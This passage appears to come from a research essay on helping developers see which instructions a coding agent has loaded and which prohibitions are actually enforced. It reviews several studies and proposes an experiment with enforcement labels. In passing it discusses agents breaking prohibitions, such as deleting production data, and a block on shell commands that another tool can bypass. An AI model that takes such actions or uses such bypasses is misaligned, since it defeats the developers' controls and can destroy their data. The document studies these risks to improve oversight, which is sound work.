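Some evidence suggests that people stop checking whatever a tool has not flagged. In *Semantic Commit*, Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025) built an interface for updating documents such as Cursor rules files, game designs and an AI's stored memories about its user. When someone adds a statement, the interface highlights existing statements that may conflict with the new one. Five of the 12 people who tried it skipped parts of the document that it had not highlighted.

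Each participant used SemanticCommit and ChatGPT's Canvas editor to add new information to lists of 30 items. With SemanticCommit, half of them always checked for conflicts before letting the AI change anything. Participants individually triggered an average of 4 edits per task with SemanticCommit and 0.65 with Canvas. They took longer with SemanticCommit (5 minutes 41 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 7 seconds) but did not report a significantly higher workload. Canvas found none of the conflicts in 18 cases, and participants accepted the result without checking further in 9 of those.

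In these results, users were more engaged and felt more in control, but took somewhat longer. Vaithilingam and colleagues did not test whether an agent would behave better with the revised lists. The lists concerned a game and a user's finances, not limits on an agent. SemanticCommit could help a developer notice that "delete old records weekly" conflicts with "never delete data without asking", but resolving the conflict would not enforce the resulting instruction.

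Checking before changing could also help with permission rules. Before saving a rule, the harness could run it against the agent's commands from the past month and list which ones it would have blocked, asked about or allowed. People who choose "ask" because it seems cautious, as most did in Yan's permission experiment, could then see how many decisions they were only postponing.

But past commands are an incomplete guide. Yan describes an evaluation of Janus, a system that can turn one permission decision into a broader rule. In that evaluation, a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one. A preview also can't include a destructive command the agent has never tried.

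A trial run could fill part of this gap. Developers can test the forbidden action by hand on a copy of the database, and the product could automate this by attempting the action through each available tool and reporting which attempts succeeded. This should help developers predict whether the agent could take the action, if the copy has the same permissions as the original and the trial covers every route. No one has tested whether developers would run the trial or act on the results.

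### Showing what the agent has received and followed

A developer may not know which instructions the agent has received. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code by default reads a project's AGENTS.md only if there is no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md. Adding a private CLAUDE.local.md with one personal preference therefore silently stops the agent from reading AGENTS.md, including any prohibitions in it.

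An interface could show users which instruction files are loaded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes panels that show what an agent remembers, which tools it can use and how full its context window is. Such a panel could also compare the instructions before and after each context compaction and mark any that the summary dropped. This is promising because there is evidence that restating a lost instruction reduces violations, but nobody appears to have tested such a panel on users.

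*Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) classifies instruction files as always loaded but only advisory, so the panel would have to visibly distinguish "loaded" from "enforced". Users could easily take a green "loaded" mark beside a prohibition to mean that the prohibition is enforced.

*ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows users which rules apply at each step of an agent's plan. Before the agent can mark a step as complete, it has to submit evidence, such as code and tests, that it followed each of these rules, and the user can review that evidence. Over 36 sessions, this raised the share of rules that agents followed from 51% to 80%.

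That is a large gain, and more direct than any change in trust. But ZORO's designers call this stage "Enforce", and a user who took the word literally would expect far better than 80%. The requirement that the agent submit the evidence also comes from another instruction file. Ma and colleagues studied how 12 people worked with ZORO, but their qualitative study can't establish whether the display made those people's expectations more accurate.

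A record of how often an agent followed a rule might inform users better if it counted only the sessions where the rule applied. The benchmark *Harness-IF* (2026) uses rules narrow enough for a grader to mark each run as a pass, a fail or not applicable. If a deletion rule applied in only three of 300 sessions and the agent followed it each time, an honest display would read "followed 3 out of 3 times", not "300 sessions, no violations".

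### An experiment on enforcement labels

None of the studies compares an ordinary instruction file with one that labels how each instruction is enforced. An experiment could make this comparison with developers who already use coding agents. Each would receive the same project, with a realistic customer database and an instruction file containing eight prohibitions. One of these, "Never delete production data without asking me", would have no enforcement. Software would enforce four of the other seven, chosen at random for each developer so that no one could tell from the wording which were enforced. All the developers could inspect the permission settings, but only half would see labels.

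The experiment would have three stages:

1. Developers say, for each prohibition, whether anything would stop the agent from breaking it, and in how many of 100 sessions the agent would break it.
2. They prepare the project for the agent to work on overnight. They can restrict its database account, write permission rules, make a backup or change nothing.
3. Researchers run the agent 20 times on a copy of each developer's setup, with tasks that tempt it to break the prohibitions, and count the unwanted actions and permanent losses.

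The first stage measures prediction, the second reliance and the third harm. Effort is the time developers spend, plus any legitimate work their new controls block. The main measure would be the share of developers who protect the production database. Researchers should also check whether developers add more protection where a prohibition is unenforced than where it is enforced. If labels increase protection equally in both cases, they have made developers more cautious in general without helping them identify where caution is needed.

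The first stage should include a trap based on the padlock, in which one of the enforced prohibitions blocks a shell command but leaves another tool able to do the same thing. If developers who saw the labels were more likely than those without them to believe that the agent could not perform the action at all, the labels would have created a new false belief.

Suppose 30% of developers with an ordinary file protect the database. A study with about 93 developers per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. But it would provide little evidence against labels, because even if it found no difference between the groups, the true gain could still plausibly be 13 percentage points. If the researchers decided in advance that a gain below 10 points was too small to matter, they would need a larger study. With labels that had no effect, about 330 developers per group would give them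 an 80% chance of ruling out a gain above 10 points.

A 95% interval entirely below 10 points would count against labels, even if developers trusted them, liked them and could repeat what they meant. A clear increase in permanent losses would also count against them. This might happen if seeing "blocked" beside four prohibitions made developers less careful about the others. A favourable result would need to be repeated after a month of ordinary use, when the labels were no longer new.
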